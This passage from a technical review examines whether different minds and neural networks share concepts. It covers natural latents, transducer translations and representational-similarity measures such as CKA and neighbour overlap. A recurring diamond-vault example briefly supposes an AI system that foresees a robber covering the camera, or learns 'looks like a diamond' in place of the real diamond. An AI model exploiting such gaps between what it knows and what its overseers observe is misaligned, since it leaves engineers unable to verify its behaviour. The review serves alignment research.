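These are large errors for variables that contain at most one bit. If Alice uses X₁ and Bob uses X₂, his concept is missing 0.47 bits of hers, which is the most the theorem allows. Yet two raters who agreed nine times out of ten would usually count as reliable. A concept can therefore be quite useful for prediction and still fall well short of what the guarantee requires.

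If each part of the world contained five noisy copies of the hidden coin instead of one, a majority vote within either part would almost always be right, and the redundancy error would fall below 0.02 bits. For a thousand rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend a similar grouping, with each half of the rolls treated as one part, because a single roll gives very little information about the die's bias but 500 rolls give a lot. Grouping also improves the error bound, which gets worse as the number of parts increases. The same approach works for a category such as dogs. One dog may have three legs, but two separate groups of a thousand randomly chosen dogs would each give a good idea of what dogs are like in general.

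### How exact does redundancy have to be?

Even after grouping die rolls or coin flips, different batches can give slightly different estimates of the bias. One batch of flips might suggest 0.612 and another 0.598, so no function applied to each batch separately will reliably give the same three-digit estimate. Rounding to the nearest tenth makes the batches agree more often, but it discards information about the bias that the batches still share.

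*Natural Latents: The Math* avoids this problem with a weaker condition. The parts must give nearly the same information about the latent variable, but they don't have to determine it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell call latent variables that remain somewhat uncertain in this way stochastic. The uncertainty matters, as the die example shows. The exact average frequencies in the rolls seem almost the same as the die's bias, but anyone who knows these frequencies and all the rolls but one can work out the missing roll by seeing which result is short. The rolls are therefore far from independent given the exact frequencies, so the frequencies are not a natural latent, even though the slightly uncertain bias is.

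Stochastic natural latents give a weaker guarantee, because each agent's version may include noise that is unrelated to the other's. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to use the exact kind. They believed they had proved that wherever there is an approximate stochastic natural latent, there is also an approximate natural latent of the exact kind, which would have let them simplify the theory without losing any of its examples. But the proof had a "fatal flaw", according to a correction added to the forum version of their paper, also called *Natural Latents*, and the question is still open. The flaw doesn't affect the theorems about translation, but it leaves some doubt about how many of the examples that motivated the theory satisfy the stricter definition closely enough for the guarantee to be useful.

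### What the agents have to agree on

The guarantee tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but Alice and Bob's predictions about X₁ and X₂ have to match. Two equally good weather forecasters might come close, but a person and a much more capable AI may not, and the cases where they differ are often the ones that matter. In the diamond example, the engineers and the system might expect the same camera images on an ordinary day. But if the system has worked out that a robber is about to cover the lens, it expects different images than the engineers do, and the theorem no longer applies.

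The two minds also need to be observing the same things. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a follow-up to *A Test Suite for Concepts*, stresses that every latent variable belongs to a particular environment. Language models have mostly observed human-written text and human ratings of the models' answers. That is a different environment from the physical world people grow up in, although it contains a great deal of information about that world.

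Even agents with the same observations might divide them differently. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles on a line that are always on the same side of the origin. If each particle's position is one part, you can tell from either part which side both particles are on, so that fact is redundant. But a physicist could describe the same system equally well by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. You can't tell from the distance which side they are on, so the redundancy disappears.

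Wentworth replied that there is a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, because causes act locally. A variable that mixed the states of five widely separated patches of space would make no sense to use, and no agent's senses would deliver the world in that form. How an agent describes each patch internally doesn't matter, because that leaves the information in the patch unchanged. One of the reviewers was not convinced, objecting that physicists ordinarily use the centre of mass, which can combine particles that are far apart, and that a long series of local changes to a description can add up to one that mixes distant places.

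Wentworth's reply seems reasonable for objects such as diamonds and trees, which occupy definite places and which observers see from definite angles. It is less clear how the reply would apply to monogamy, which *A Test Suite for Concepts* lists as an example the theory should handle. Someone would have to specify which parts of the world monogamy is supposed to mediate between and be recoverable from, and two minds might reasonably choose different parts.

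### Wholes that no part reveals

Redundancy seems to rule out other familiar concepts besides the number three. One critic asked Wentworth to think of a dog as a collection of atoms. A single atom could belong to a dog, a cat or an elephant, so an observer can't tell from it that there is a dog. Larger pieces are better evidence, especially if they contain DNA. But the critic also imagined a tiny machine, built atom by atom, that can either travel or collect resources. The position of a single limb might fit both activities, so an observer would have to look at the limbs together to tell what the machine is doing.

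Information of this kind is called synergistic. The simplest example is whether two random bits are equal. Either bit alone provides no information about the answer, but the two together determine it, which is the opposite extreme from redundancy.

Wentworth agreed that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions. Requiring only that an observer could still recognise the dog if any one atom were missing is too weak, since people can recognise a dog with far more than one atom missing. He would like a condition in between, such as being able to recognise the dog from most random selections of 2% of its atoms. The obvious way to state this fails because a cryptographer can split a secret so that any 2% of the pieces reveal all of it and any smaller number reveal nothing. A dog's atoms don't seem to work like this. Such schemes also need each piece to hold an enormous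 amount of information, so Wentworth thinks limiting the size of the pieces might exclude them. The critic preferred to build concepts up in levels, with molecules defined over atoms and larger things defined over molecules, but admitted that this didn't quite work yet either.

*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* describes natural latents as "finicky" to find because the requirements are so strict, but very good once found. That seems fair, since the theorem gives a strong guarantee for any concept that qualifies but doesn't establish how many human concepts do.

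### A function nobody can compute

Suppose all the conditions hold for the diamond. Alice is an engineer whose latent variable is whether the diamond is in the room, and Bob is a planner that models every atom. The theorem then implies that the diamond's presence is a function of Bob's latent variables, which the engineers presumably believed already. The function could depend on the position of every atom Bob tracks. The engineers still need a way to find that function and evaluate it.

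Chan, Lang and Jenner made the general point in 2023 that all of Wentworth's results are about information, and information theory doesn't account for how hard that information is to extract. Their extreme example is a one-way permutation, a function from cryptography that scrambles its input and is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled version contains all the information in the original, so each is formally a function of the other. But if one mind stored the concept "tree" and another stored it scrambled this way, nobody would say they had recognisably the same concept.

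Wentworth said he fully agreed and had spent the previous month working mainly on this problem. Alice's task gets somewhat easier if Bob's latent variable is also natural, because his variable then contains no information about the observations that hers lacks. She no longer has to pick her concept out of a description of every atom. But matching the two variables could still be as hard as matching a message to its scrambled version.

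Another commenter on the review argued that if all minds are supposed to arrive at the same abstractions, someone should study how they learn them, including how many examples and how much computation it would take. Two agents could share a natural latent in principle but never acquire it in practice, and the theorems apply only to agents that have finished learning.

### How solid is the rest of the theory?

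The core theorem is easy to check, but the claims around it have been less reliable. Wentworth once hoped to show that when an abstraction accounts for what the parts of a system have in common, the remaining details follow one of a simple family of probability distributions. This would have made abstractions much easier to calculate. His proof was wrong, and he told the reviewers there was an 80% chance that the whole statement was too. The proof about stochastic natural latents also failed later.

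Wentworth defends working informally. He thinks researchers should add formal detail only once they know which formalism is right, and that academic incentives favour results that are easy to defend over results that help find the truth. The reviewers accepted part of this but thought he would reach true results faster with more precision. By 2025 he and Lorell had largely met two of the reviewers' complaints, since their paper states its theorems exactly, covers finite systems and states the approximation errors explicitly.

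The complaint about examples has lasted longer. *A Test Suite for Concepts* objects to the amount of "hand-waving" involved in connecting the mathematics to particular things. It proposes working through a fixed list of nouns, just as programmers run the same tests on every new version of a program. The list includes balls and a ball called Bluey, and dogs and a dog called Fido, because a theory that handles a category may not handle an individual. It also includes consciousness and monogamy. A reader suggested adding chairs. Rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common physically, and the reader suspected that they are united by one person being able to sit on them, which is a different kind of unity from that of dogs or a gas.

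One critic of the 2025 edition of *The Plan* compares the approach to that of Aristotle's followers, who Francis Bacon complained had jumped from a few cases to a general theory. The critic argues that natural latents lump together importantly different things, such as a particular rigid object and a category like "tree", and that the theory is too simple to be useful. The critic admitted to not having followed the work closely since mid-2024, but the objection has some force because a coin is still the only case with a full numerical answer.

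*The Plan* lists several things that natural latents don't provide, including representation. Natural latents may also identify the variables that belong in a law without giving the law. For a gas, they could pick out pressure, volume and temperature, but not the fact that pressure times volume is proportional to temperature. They also don't explain how to generate a realistic small region of a system from its high-level description. Wentworth would also like to know why so many technical descriptions, from electronic circuits to dependency graphs, take the form of boxes joined by lines, and whether all natural abstractions can take this form.

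A commenter offered another explanation for the diagrams, which is that people can't keep track of many interacting causes, so they draw diagrams only of things that suit diagrams. No textbook has a diagram that explains why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C. The answer depends on countless small interactions between molecules, and textbooks describe the computer simulation instead. If the commenter is right, the popularity of such diagrams reflects the limits of human minds more than the structure of the world.

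It is also unclear how a mind should divide its knowledge among concepts. Balls travel through the air as a unit when thrown, but so do many other objects, so this fact may or may not belong to the concept of a ball. An orange could count as a kind of fruit or a kind of ball. *The Plan* reports some progress, since the conditions for natural latents can sometimes separate a circuit into its wires and transistors. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* expresses more doubt and allows that every mind may be improvising.

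### Machines with the same behaviour

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) represents a world model as a transducer, a machine with hidden states that takes in actions and produces observations. One example has two states and alternates between outputting 0 and 1 as long as the user chooses "continue". Choosing "stay" freezes it for a step. A four-state machine with two copies of each state could behave identically, and merging the copies turns it into the two-state machine without changing what happens at any step.

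This kind of translation is more demanding than the one in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, because the map between machines has to preserve how the hidden states change as well as the information in them. It also relies on a much stronger assumption, that the machines give the same probabilities for every sequence of observations after every sequence of actions. The hope is that all the machines with a given behaviour simplify to a single smallest one, which they would then share.

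This is false for ordinary transducers. Earlier work had shown that some behaviours have no single smallest machine, and Cifuentes showed that allowing some error does not solve the problem. He found a behaviour for which no error below 1 is enough, on a scale where an error of 1 would let any machine count as a simplification of any other. When he also let the machines imitate the behaviour only approximately, there was still no common machine for any error below one half. His counterexample is simple, and he doubts that any reasonable restriction on the behaviours would avoid the problem.

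Restricting the machines to linear transducers works better. In a linear transducer, the hidden state is a list of numbers, and each step multiplies it by a matrix. The numbers don't have to be probabilities and can be negative. If a finite list is enough to reproduce a behaviour, the smallest linear transducer for it is unique apart from the choice of coordinates. Cifuentes proves that if two behaviours differ by at most ε, and ε is small enough, the smallest linear transducer for one maps onto the smallest for the other with an error of at most 2Γε, where Γ is a constant that depends on the behaviour.

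The proof uses a table with a row for every possible past and a column for every possible future. Each entry is the probability of that past followed by that future. A small change in behaviour changes each entry only slightly, so the rows of one table still match the rows of the other. This addresses a weakness in Wentworth and Lorell's set-up, which requires the two agents' predictions to match exactly. But the proof covers only the smallest linear transducers, and Cifuentes has no single error bound that works for all larger ones.

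Cifuentes also considers predictive transducers, whose hidden states contain no information about the future beyond what an observer could learn from the history of actions and observations. Experiments have found this kind of structure inside some neural networks. Nobody has yet found linear transducers there, though Cifuentes suspects they would suit networks better. The smallest predictive transducer for a behaviour treats two histories as the same state whenever they lead to the same predictions. It is unique but can be fragile, meaning that a tiny change in the behaviour can change the transducer a lot. Cifuentes constructs a series of behaviours that come arbitrarily close to a given behaviour, while their smallest predictive transducers always differ from the original's by an error of at least one half.

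The trouble is that two behaviours can be nearly identical overall and still lead to completely different predictions after a very unlikely event, and a predictive transducer needs a state for that event however unlikely it is. Cifuentes can restore the result by requiring the behaviours to make similar predictions after every possible history. That requirement would be hard for the engineers and their AI system to meet, because they could agree about the vault on thousands of ordinary days and still have very different expectations once a robber has touched the camera.

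## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same representations?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems guarantee a translation between minds that meet strict conditions, but nobody has shown that trained neural networks meet them. Researchers can still compare two separately trained networks directly by giving them the same inputs, recording how each network represents every input, and measuring how similar the two sets of representations are. If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds for neural networks, we might expect their representations to become more similar as the networks become more capable.

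*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, on different kinds of data, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. Most later work tests this claim. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and Huh et al. think that networks trained on either one recover more and more of the reality behind them. Their hypothesis is about how a network arranges many inputs relative to one another, whereas Wentworth's is about particular concepts, so evidence for the Platonic hypothesis supports his only indirectly.

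In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a simple learned connection, a technique called stitching. The combination still performed well, even though one network had learned to classify objects and the other to classify places. Early layers were easier to swap than late ones.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. First, each additional task rules out some representations. A network that only has to separate day from night can use brightness alone, but one that must also name animals, read signs and judge distances has far fewer options. Second, larger networks have more capacity. If there is a best representation, two small networks may be unable to express it and end up with different approximations, while two large ones can both reach it. Third, training favours simple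 fits over the many convoluted ones possible in a large network, partly because engineers often penalise large weights.

These causes are plausible, but they depend on the tasks, which people choose, and on the network's design, because a representation that is simple for one type of network may be complicated for another. Huh et al. restrict their claim to systems that do well at many tasks, since a system that only predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that only keeps a car in its lane.

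They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Suppose that the world is a sequence of separate events, and that each kind of event produces exactly one picture and exactly one word. A network sees pairs of pictures and learns to distinguish pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best such network gives pictures of events *a* and *b* a similarity of

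log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) · P(*b*)) ]

plus a constant, where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two events occur close together. For example, if lightning and thunder each occur in 1% of moments and occur together in 0.5%, the formula gives log 50, or about 3.9. For unrelated events it gives 0. A network that learns from the words in the same way arrives at the same numbers, because the words occur together exactly as often as the pictures do.

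Huh et al. tested this on colours and found that how often colours occur together in images and in text gives roughly the same map of which colours are similar. But they acknowledge that their proof requires each observation to contain all the information in the event. A photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example. A camera that produces the same picture for a diamond and for a photograph of a diamond also fails this requirement. The proof therefore doesn't cover the cases in which a system could pursue the signal instead of the thing it represents.

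### Two ways to score agreement

Researchers compare two networks' representations by comparing the relations among inputs within each network. Comparing the representations number by number would be pointless, because one may contain more numbers than the other, and the fifth number in one need not correspond to the fifth in the other.

Neighbour overlap, the main measure that Huh et al. used, compares the *k* inputs closest to a given input in each network. The score is the fraction of these neighbours that the two networks share, averaged over all inputs. Two unrelated networks tested on *n* inputs would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average.

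Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every similarity, including those between distant inputs. For each network, researchers make a table K of the similarity between every pair of inputs and subtract the averages, so that shifting all the points together makes no difference. They then treat each table as one long list of numbers and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ · ‖K_B‖).

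A score of 1 means that the tables are the same apart from overall scale.

The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose that three tiny networks each represent six pictures by a single number, and take *k* = 1.

| Network | Cat | Dog | Car | Van | Rose | Tulip | Neighbour overlap with A | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 1 | 0.25 |
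| C | 0 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Each picture has the same nearest neighbour in network B as in A, so the overlap is perfect. But B puts the animals between the vehicles and the flowers, and its CKA with A is only 0.25. Network C keeps nearly all of A's layout but moves the dog towards the car. This changes the dog's nearest neighbour, so the overlap falls to five sixths, while CKA stays high. If having the concept "animal" means grouping cats with dogs, B has it and C arguably doesn't, even though C has the higher CKA with A.

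Huh et al. applied neighbour overlap to 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks had representations more like one another's. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched the vision models' neighbours among the pictures.

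The highest of these scores was only about 0.16, which means the two models agreed on one or two neighbours out of ten. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would agree on about 0.1 neighbours on average. Huh et al. leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Longer, more detailed captions raised the score, so some of the gap probably comes from captions that leave out most of the picture.

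### Correcting the scores for chance

Capable networks also tend to be wider and deeper, and both can raise a similarity score by themselves. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) explains that randomly placed points in a wide network are nearly all at right angles to one another. Each table of similarities therefore has large numbers where an input is compared with itself and small numbers everywhere else, so even unrelated networks produce tables that look alike. As a result, CKA rises with width when the number of test inputs is fixed. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this, since its chance level depends only on *k* and *n*.

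Deeper networks can score higher by chance because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 chance scores is likely to be well above their average.

Gröger et al. correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair each picture with a randomly chosen caption, repeat the whole analysis including the search for the best layers, and do this many times. This gives a threshold τ that the score would rarely exceed by chance, for example only 5% of the time. A raw score *s* then becomes

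max[0, (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ)].

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions as Huh et al. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger et al. also tested whether models agree on the distances between nearby inputs, and found no agreement beyond chance. Videos paired with text gave the same pattern, at least with the larger video models.

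They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, and they call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because networks that agreed on every distance would automatically agree on neighbours. Capable networks would be like A and B in the example above.

### Is the large-scale agreement really gone?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied in October that the correction itself can remove the trend. They calculate that if the pictures and captions are shuffled, CKA averages

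√(*d*_A · *d*_B)/(*n* − 1),

where *d*_A and *d*_B are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two layers use. For 1,024 inputs and 100 effective dimensions in each layer, this is about 0.10. For 400 dimensions it is about 0.39. Different layers of the same network can therefore have very different chance levels.

The correction can understate a match when only the best layer counts, because the best real score and the best shuffled score can come from different layers. Suppose one layer has a real score of 0.40 and a chance level of 0.05, while another has a real score of 0.35 and a chance level of 0.30. The correction then compares the first layer's 0.40 with a shuffled score of about 0.30 from the second, giving (0.40 − 0.30)/0.70, or about 0.14. Correcting the first layer by its own chance level would have given about 0.37. If larger models have some layers with very high chance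 levels, the correction lowers their scores too much even when their best match is in another layer.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. For each family, they calculated how consistently CKA with vision models rises with language model size, on a scale where 1 means every larger model scores higher.

| Language models | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
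|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in the Pythia family, where the raw scores rose faster than the chance levels. When Shi et al. compared layers at a fixed depth instead of searching for the best one, the trend in corrected CKA kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that large-scale convergence is still an open question.

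This seems right, although their own evidence is fragile. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically convincing. Shi et al. also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to survive correcting each layer before choosing the best, but it didn't. Clipping extreme values, as Huh et al. did, can even reverse a trend. At middle depth in the BLOOMZ models, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with clipping, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it, so neighbour overlap is also sensitive to such choices.

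In September, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) had objected to the Aristotelian reading for another reason. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them, so switching between them changes two things at once. The researchers therefore used a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. They connected all the inputs in each network into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counted the connections the two trees share. After correction, this score also rose with capability. When they also required the lengths of the shared connections to match, agreement fell and the trend flattened, for both trees and neighbours.

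You et al. infer that networks share relations at every scale and disagree mainly about distances. But a shortest tree connecting all the inputs always links each one to its nearest neighbour, so part of the tree reflects only local relations. Shi et al. found that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the connections that vision and language models share. The other links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but showed no clear trend with model size. The tree therefore adds less evidence of global agreement than it appears to.

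The measured similarity also depends on the number of test inputs. Shi et al. measured the overlap of ten nearest neighbours between vision and language models, and the typical score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the test set grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures. An earlier study, Koepke et al.'s *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), had found a similar drop and concluded that the models share only coarse structure. Shi et al. attribute at least part of the fall to the measure, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set are much closer together and matching them requires finer distinctions. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures, the score stayed roughly stable.

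Chance levels fell even faster, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so agreement rose from about twice chance to about fourteen times chance. A natural interpretation is that both models put dogs near dogs but differ on which ten of several thousand dog photographs are the most alike. This might be enough for the models to share the concept "dog", but it is less encouraging for a goal that depends on fine distinctions, such as between a diamond and a good fake.

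### Untrained networks agree too

If learning about the world makes networks alike, they should become more alike during training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found the opposite for language models. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 16 models from eight families. Fourteen of the models had an average CKA of 0.612 with one another, while untrained versions with random weights averaged 0.864. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 against 0.435.

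The CKA scores are raw, so the models' width may have inflated them, but width would not explain the neighbour overlap. All these models are transformers that read the same text. Even a transformer with random weights preserves some information about its input, so problems with similar wording probably stay close together. A high score between two language models is therefore weak evidence that either has learned anything about the world, unless researchers compare it with the score for untrained versions.

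This result is less of a problem for comparisons between vision and language models. One network reads a caption and the other processes the pixels of a picture, so there is no shared wording to make their representations similar before training. Any agreement after training is more likely to come from something they learned. The cross-modal scores are much lower than those between language models, but they are probably better evidence that networks learn similar representations.

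Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at the first point where a probe could detect whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They infer that language models encode their inputs in similar ways and then reason differently. The size of the drop is uncertain because another of their comparisons gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. But a drop in similarity after the early layers fits the stitching experiments, in which early layers are the easiest to swap.

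Usama and Chang found more agreement on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If models agreed because they had understood the same thing, they should agree more on the problems they got right. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows only a few correct methods, so successful models have to use similar ones. They proposed this after seeing the results, and it still needs a separate test, but it resembles Huh et al.'s idea that demanding tasks leave few workable representations.

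### Do networks share individual features?

An engineer can't use an overall score to find which part of a network represents a diamond. To transfer a concept from one network to another, the engineer needs a feature in one that corresponds to a feature in the other. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest how shared features could produce the pattern of shared neighbours but different distances.

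Their account assumes that a network represents an object by adding together directions for its attributes, such as "furry" or "has wheels". In simplified form, the representation of an object X is

*f*(X) = Σ *m*ᵢ(X) · *a*ᵢ + noise,

where the sum covers the attributes that X has, *a*ᵢ is the network's direction for attribute *i*, and *m*ᵢ(X) is how heavily the network weights it. Which attributes an object has is a fact that all networks share. The directions, weights and noise differ between networks.

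Suppose every object has four equally weighted attributes, and the directions representing them are at right angles. If a dog and a wolf share three attributes, their similarity is 3/4. If a dog and a car share one, it is 1/4. Another network with somewhat different weights will give different similarities but still put the dog nearer the wolf, so the two networks agree on close neighbours but not on distances. Wider networks also have more room to keep the directions nearly at right angles, so some of the effect of width on CKA may reflect more accurate representation instead of chance.

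To test this, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on many models and compared the extracted features. These sparse features often agreed better between vision and language models than the original representations did. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones, as if the noise were inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so that a word a hundred times as common would have a tenth of the noise. This suggests that networks may share concepts of ordinary things but differ about rare ones.

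These results show that the sparse features have a similar overall arrangement, but not that each feature in one network has a match in another. More direct evidence comes from Dravid and colleagues (2023), who found individual neurons that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models and called them "Rosetta Neurons". This evidence is limited to vision, and finding some matching neurons doesn't show how many others have no match.

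Shi et al. cite work by Paulo and Belrose showing that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only part of their features. A feature that appears in one network but not in another may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the networks. Shi et al. also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unmatched features tend to fall within the same small groups of directions each time. For example, two training runs may both find a plane of activity related to canines but divide it along different axes. The plane might then be a better candidate for a shared concept than any single feature in it.

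There is also a risk of circularity. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that most recent methods for aligning representations and extracting concepts implicitly assume that all observations come from one underlying space and that training recovers it. Methods that extract a dictionary of features also assume that each observation involves only a few of those features. A successful match may support these assumptions, but a method built on them is poorly suited to detecting that they are false.

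### Translating from one network to another

Stitching tests agreement by checking whether one network can use another's representations, which avoids some of the arguments about scores. Huh et al. cite several cases. Merullo and colleagues (2022) connected a vision model to a language model through a single linear map, and the combined model answered questions about pictures and wrote captions well. Moschella and colleagues (2022) trained no connection at all. They described each text by its similarities to other texts instead of by the network's raw activity, which let the part of one model that reads English work with the part of another that produces output in French.

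These results are impressive, but a translation between networks is only informative if it works on inputs that weren't used to fit it, as it must when a stitched model describes new pictures. A linear map can send any *n* linearly independent points exactly onto any other *n* points. So if researchers use 1,000 captions to fit a linear translation between two networks that produce 4,096 numbers per input, they can make it perfect on those captions even if they pair one network's captions with the other's at random.

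Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the Platonic hypothesis has no definite truth value until someone specifies which differences between representations count as real. If any reversible linear map is allowed, agreement on a small sample can be trivial. If the networks must agree on exact distances, networks of different widths will almost never qualify. CKA and neighbour overlap fall between these extremes because they ignore rotations, shifts and changes of overall scale. Researchers who use these measures are therefore choosing which differences count, without defending the choice.

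Because both measures ignore rotations, they also miss some differences in how networks represent a concept. One network might have a single neuron for diamonds, while another spreads the same information over thousands of neurons. If the second representation is a rotation of the first, both measures give a perfect score. This is reasonable for deciding whether the information is arranged in the same way, but the difference matters to someone trying to find the concept.

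### Shared data and shared designs

Networks could agree because the world favours certain representations, or because the people who build them made similar choices. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of human-written text. Vision models learn from photographs people took, usually of things they found interesting and at the scale on which people live. The pictures and captions used to compare the models also come from people. A vision model and a language model could therefore agree because both reflect how people divide up the world, and their agreement would then reveal little about how a mind that learned from something else would represent it.

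Huh et al. acknowledge part of this, noting that researchers often want systems that resemble people and that the available hardware favours some designs over others. Some evidence suggests that these influences are strong. Li and colleagues (2025), whom Usama and Chang cite, found that overlap in data and tasks makes networks more similar. In Huh et al.'s experiments, vision models trained on pictures with text had representations more similar to those of language models than other vision models did, but the similarity decreased after further training to classify pictures.

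Shared data and design don't guarantee agreement, however. Suppose that a network's final step multiplies its representation *h* by a matrix *W*. If V is any reversible matrix, then

*W* · *h* = (*W* · V⁻¹) · (V · *h*),

so a network that uses V · *h* as its representation can give exactly the same answers. But the neighbours may change. Take three inputs at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3). The nearest to the first is the second, at a distance of 2. If V doubles the horizontal coordinate, the second input moves to a distance of 4, and the third becomes the nearest. No amount of data about right answers can decide between the two arrangements.

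Shi et al. showed that penalising large weights can lead separately trained networks to similar representations. They used linear autoencoders, very simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it, and trained pairs of them on data from the same source, starting from different random weights. Without the penalty, none of the 48 pairs tested at each sample size agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA. With it, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples onwards. This supports the suggestion that a preference for simplicity helps networks converge, though only in a toy case.

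They also proved that in another idealised setting, two training objectives lead networks to agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. When they tried the two objectives on real image networks with 500,000 pictures, by their strict standard all 64 pairs disagreed even about neighbours. So the theory that best explains the Aristotelian pattern failed its first test outside the idealised setting.

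Studying networks that learn from data with little human description in it is a better way to separate the world's influence from people's. Interatomic potentials, for example, predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and learn mostly from physical calculations. Shi et al. describe two studies of these models that seem to conflict. Edamadaka and colleagues (2025) averaged each model's representation over a whole structure and found strong agreement between two types of model, Orb-v3 and MACE. They also found that models become more similar to the best one as their energy predictions improve. Li and Walsh (2026) compared single atoms in crystals and found almost no overlap between the neighbours in Orb-v3's representation and those in the representations of a group of models that included MACE.

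Both could be right if the models agree about materials and disagree about the atoms inside them, or the difference could come from the data and measures. Nobody has yet compared them on the same structures with the same scores, and the scores that show the trend towards the best model weren't corrected for chance. The agreement about whole structures is still some of the more interesting evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because English captions can't explain it. But it is limited, because people designed the models and chose the materials, and the models all perform much the same task. Huh et al. had not seen the same level of convergence in robotics as in vision and language, which they attributed partly to slow, expensive hardware that limits the data.

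### Could two networks agree and still mean different things?

Some critics accept that networks are becoming more alike but reject the explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that Huh et al. never make clear what the networks are converging to. Neither the events in their idealised world nor the probability distribution over those events can be the endpoint, since neither is a representation. Knowledge of the distribution might be, but Huh et al. say little about that knowledge. This criticism seems a little harsh, since they do derive the similarities that an ideal network would have. But the derivation holds only where every observation reveals the whole event, so it doesn't settle what networks represent when their observations are partial.

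Philosophers call a related difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose an animal's brain state occurs when it sees a cow, and also when it sees a horse on a dark night. The state might represent cows and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "cow, or horse on a dark night" and always be right. Correlations can't show which is right, because the state correlates with "cow, or horse on a dark night" at least as well as with "cow". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the methods used to support the Platonic hypothesis rely on correlations of this kind, and so can't determine what a network's representation is about.

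In the example of the diamond in the vault, a network might learn the concept "diamond" or the concept "anything that looks like a diamond to the camera". Suppose engineers train two networks on footage from the vault, and the networks' representations match perfectly on nearest neighbours and on CKA. If every test picture that looks like a diamond shows a real one, the result would be the same whether both networks had learned the first concept, both had learned the second, or each had learned a different one. Adding pictures of fakes would help only if the networks had some way to tell fakes from real diamonds.

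A network may also contain information without using it. Usama and Chang trained a probe on one language model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% expected from always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions the probe relied on, between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers changed, depending on the problems. The low figures may partly mean that the probe found the wrong directions. Still, an engineer who wants a system to act on the concept of a diamond needs evidence that the system uses that concept in its decisions, and similarity scores don't provide that evidence.

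*The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends a more active analysis, based on what a representation lets a system do. In the vault, engineers could swap the diamond for a replica, keep the camera image the same, and check whether anything inside each network changes. If the camera is the only input, nothing inside them can change. If the networks also receive a scale reading and the replica is too light, a network that has the concept of a diamond should treat the replica differently from the diamond. Two networks that share the concept should make this distinction in the same situations.

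## Do networks represent things the way people do?

Two networks could share a concept of a diamond that differs from the engineers' concept, so researchers have to compare networks with people directly. This is harder than comparing two networks, because nobody can record a person's representation of a diamond as a list of numbers. Psychologists instead infer people's representations from their choices, and researchers have started giving the same choices to networks.

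### Picking the odd one out

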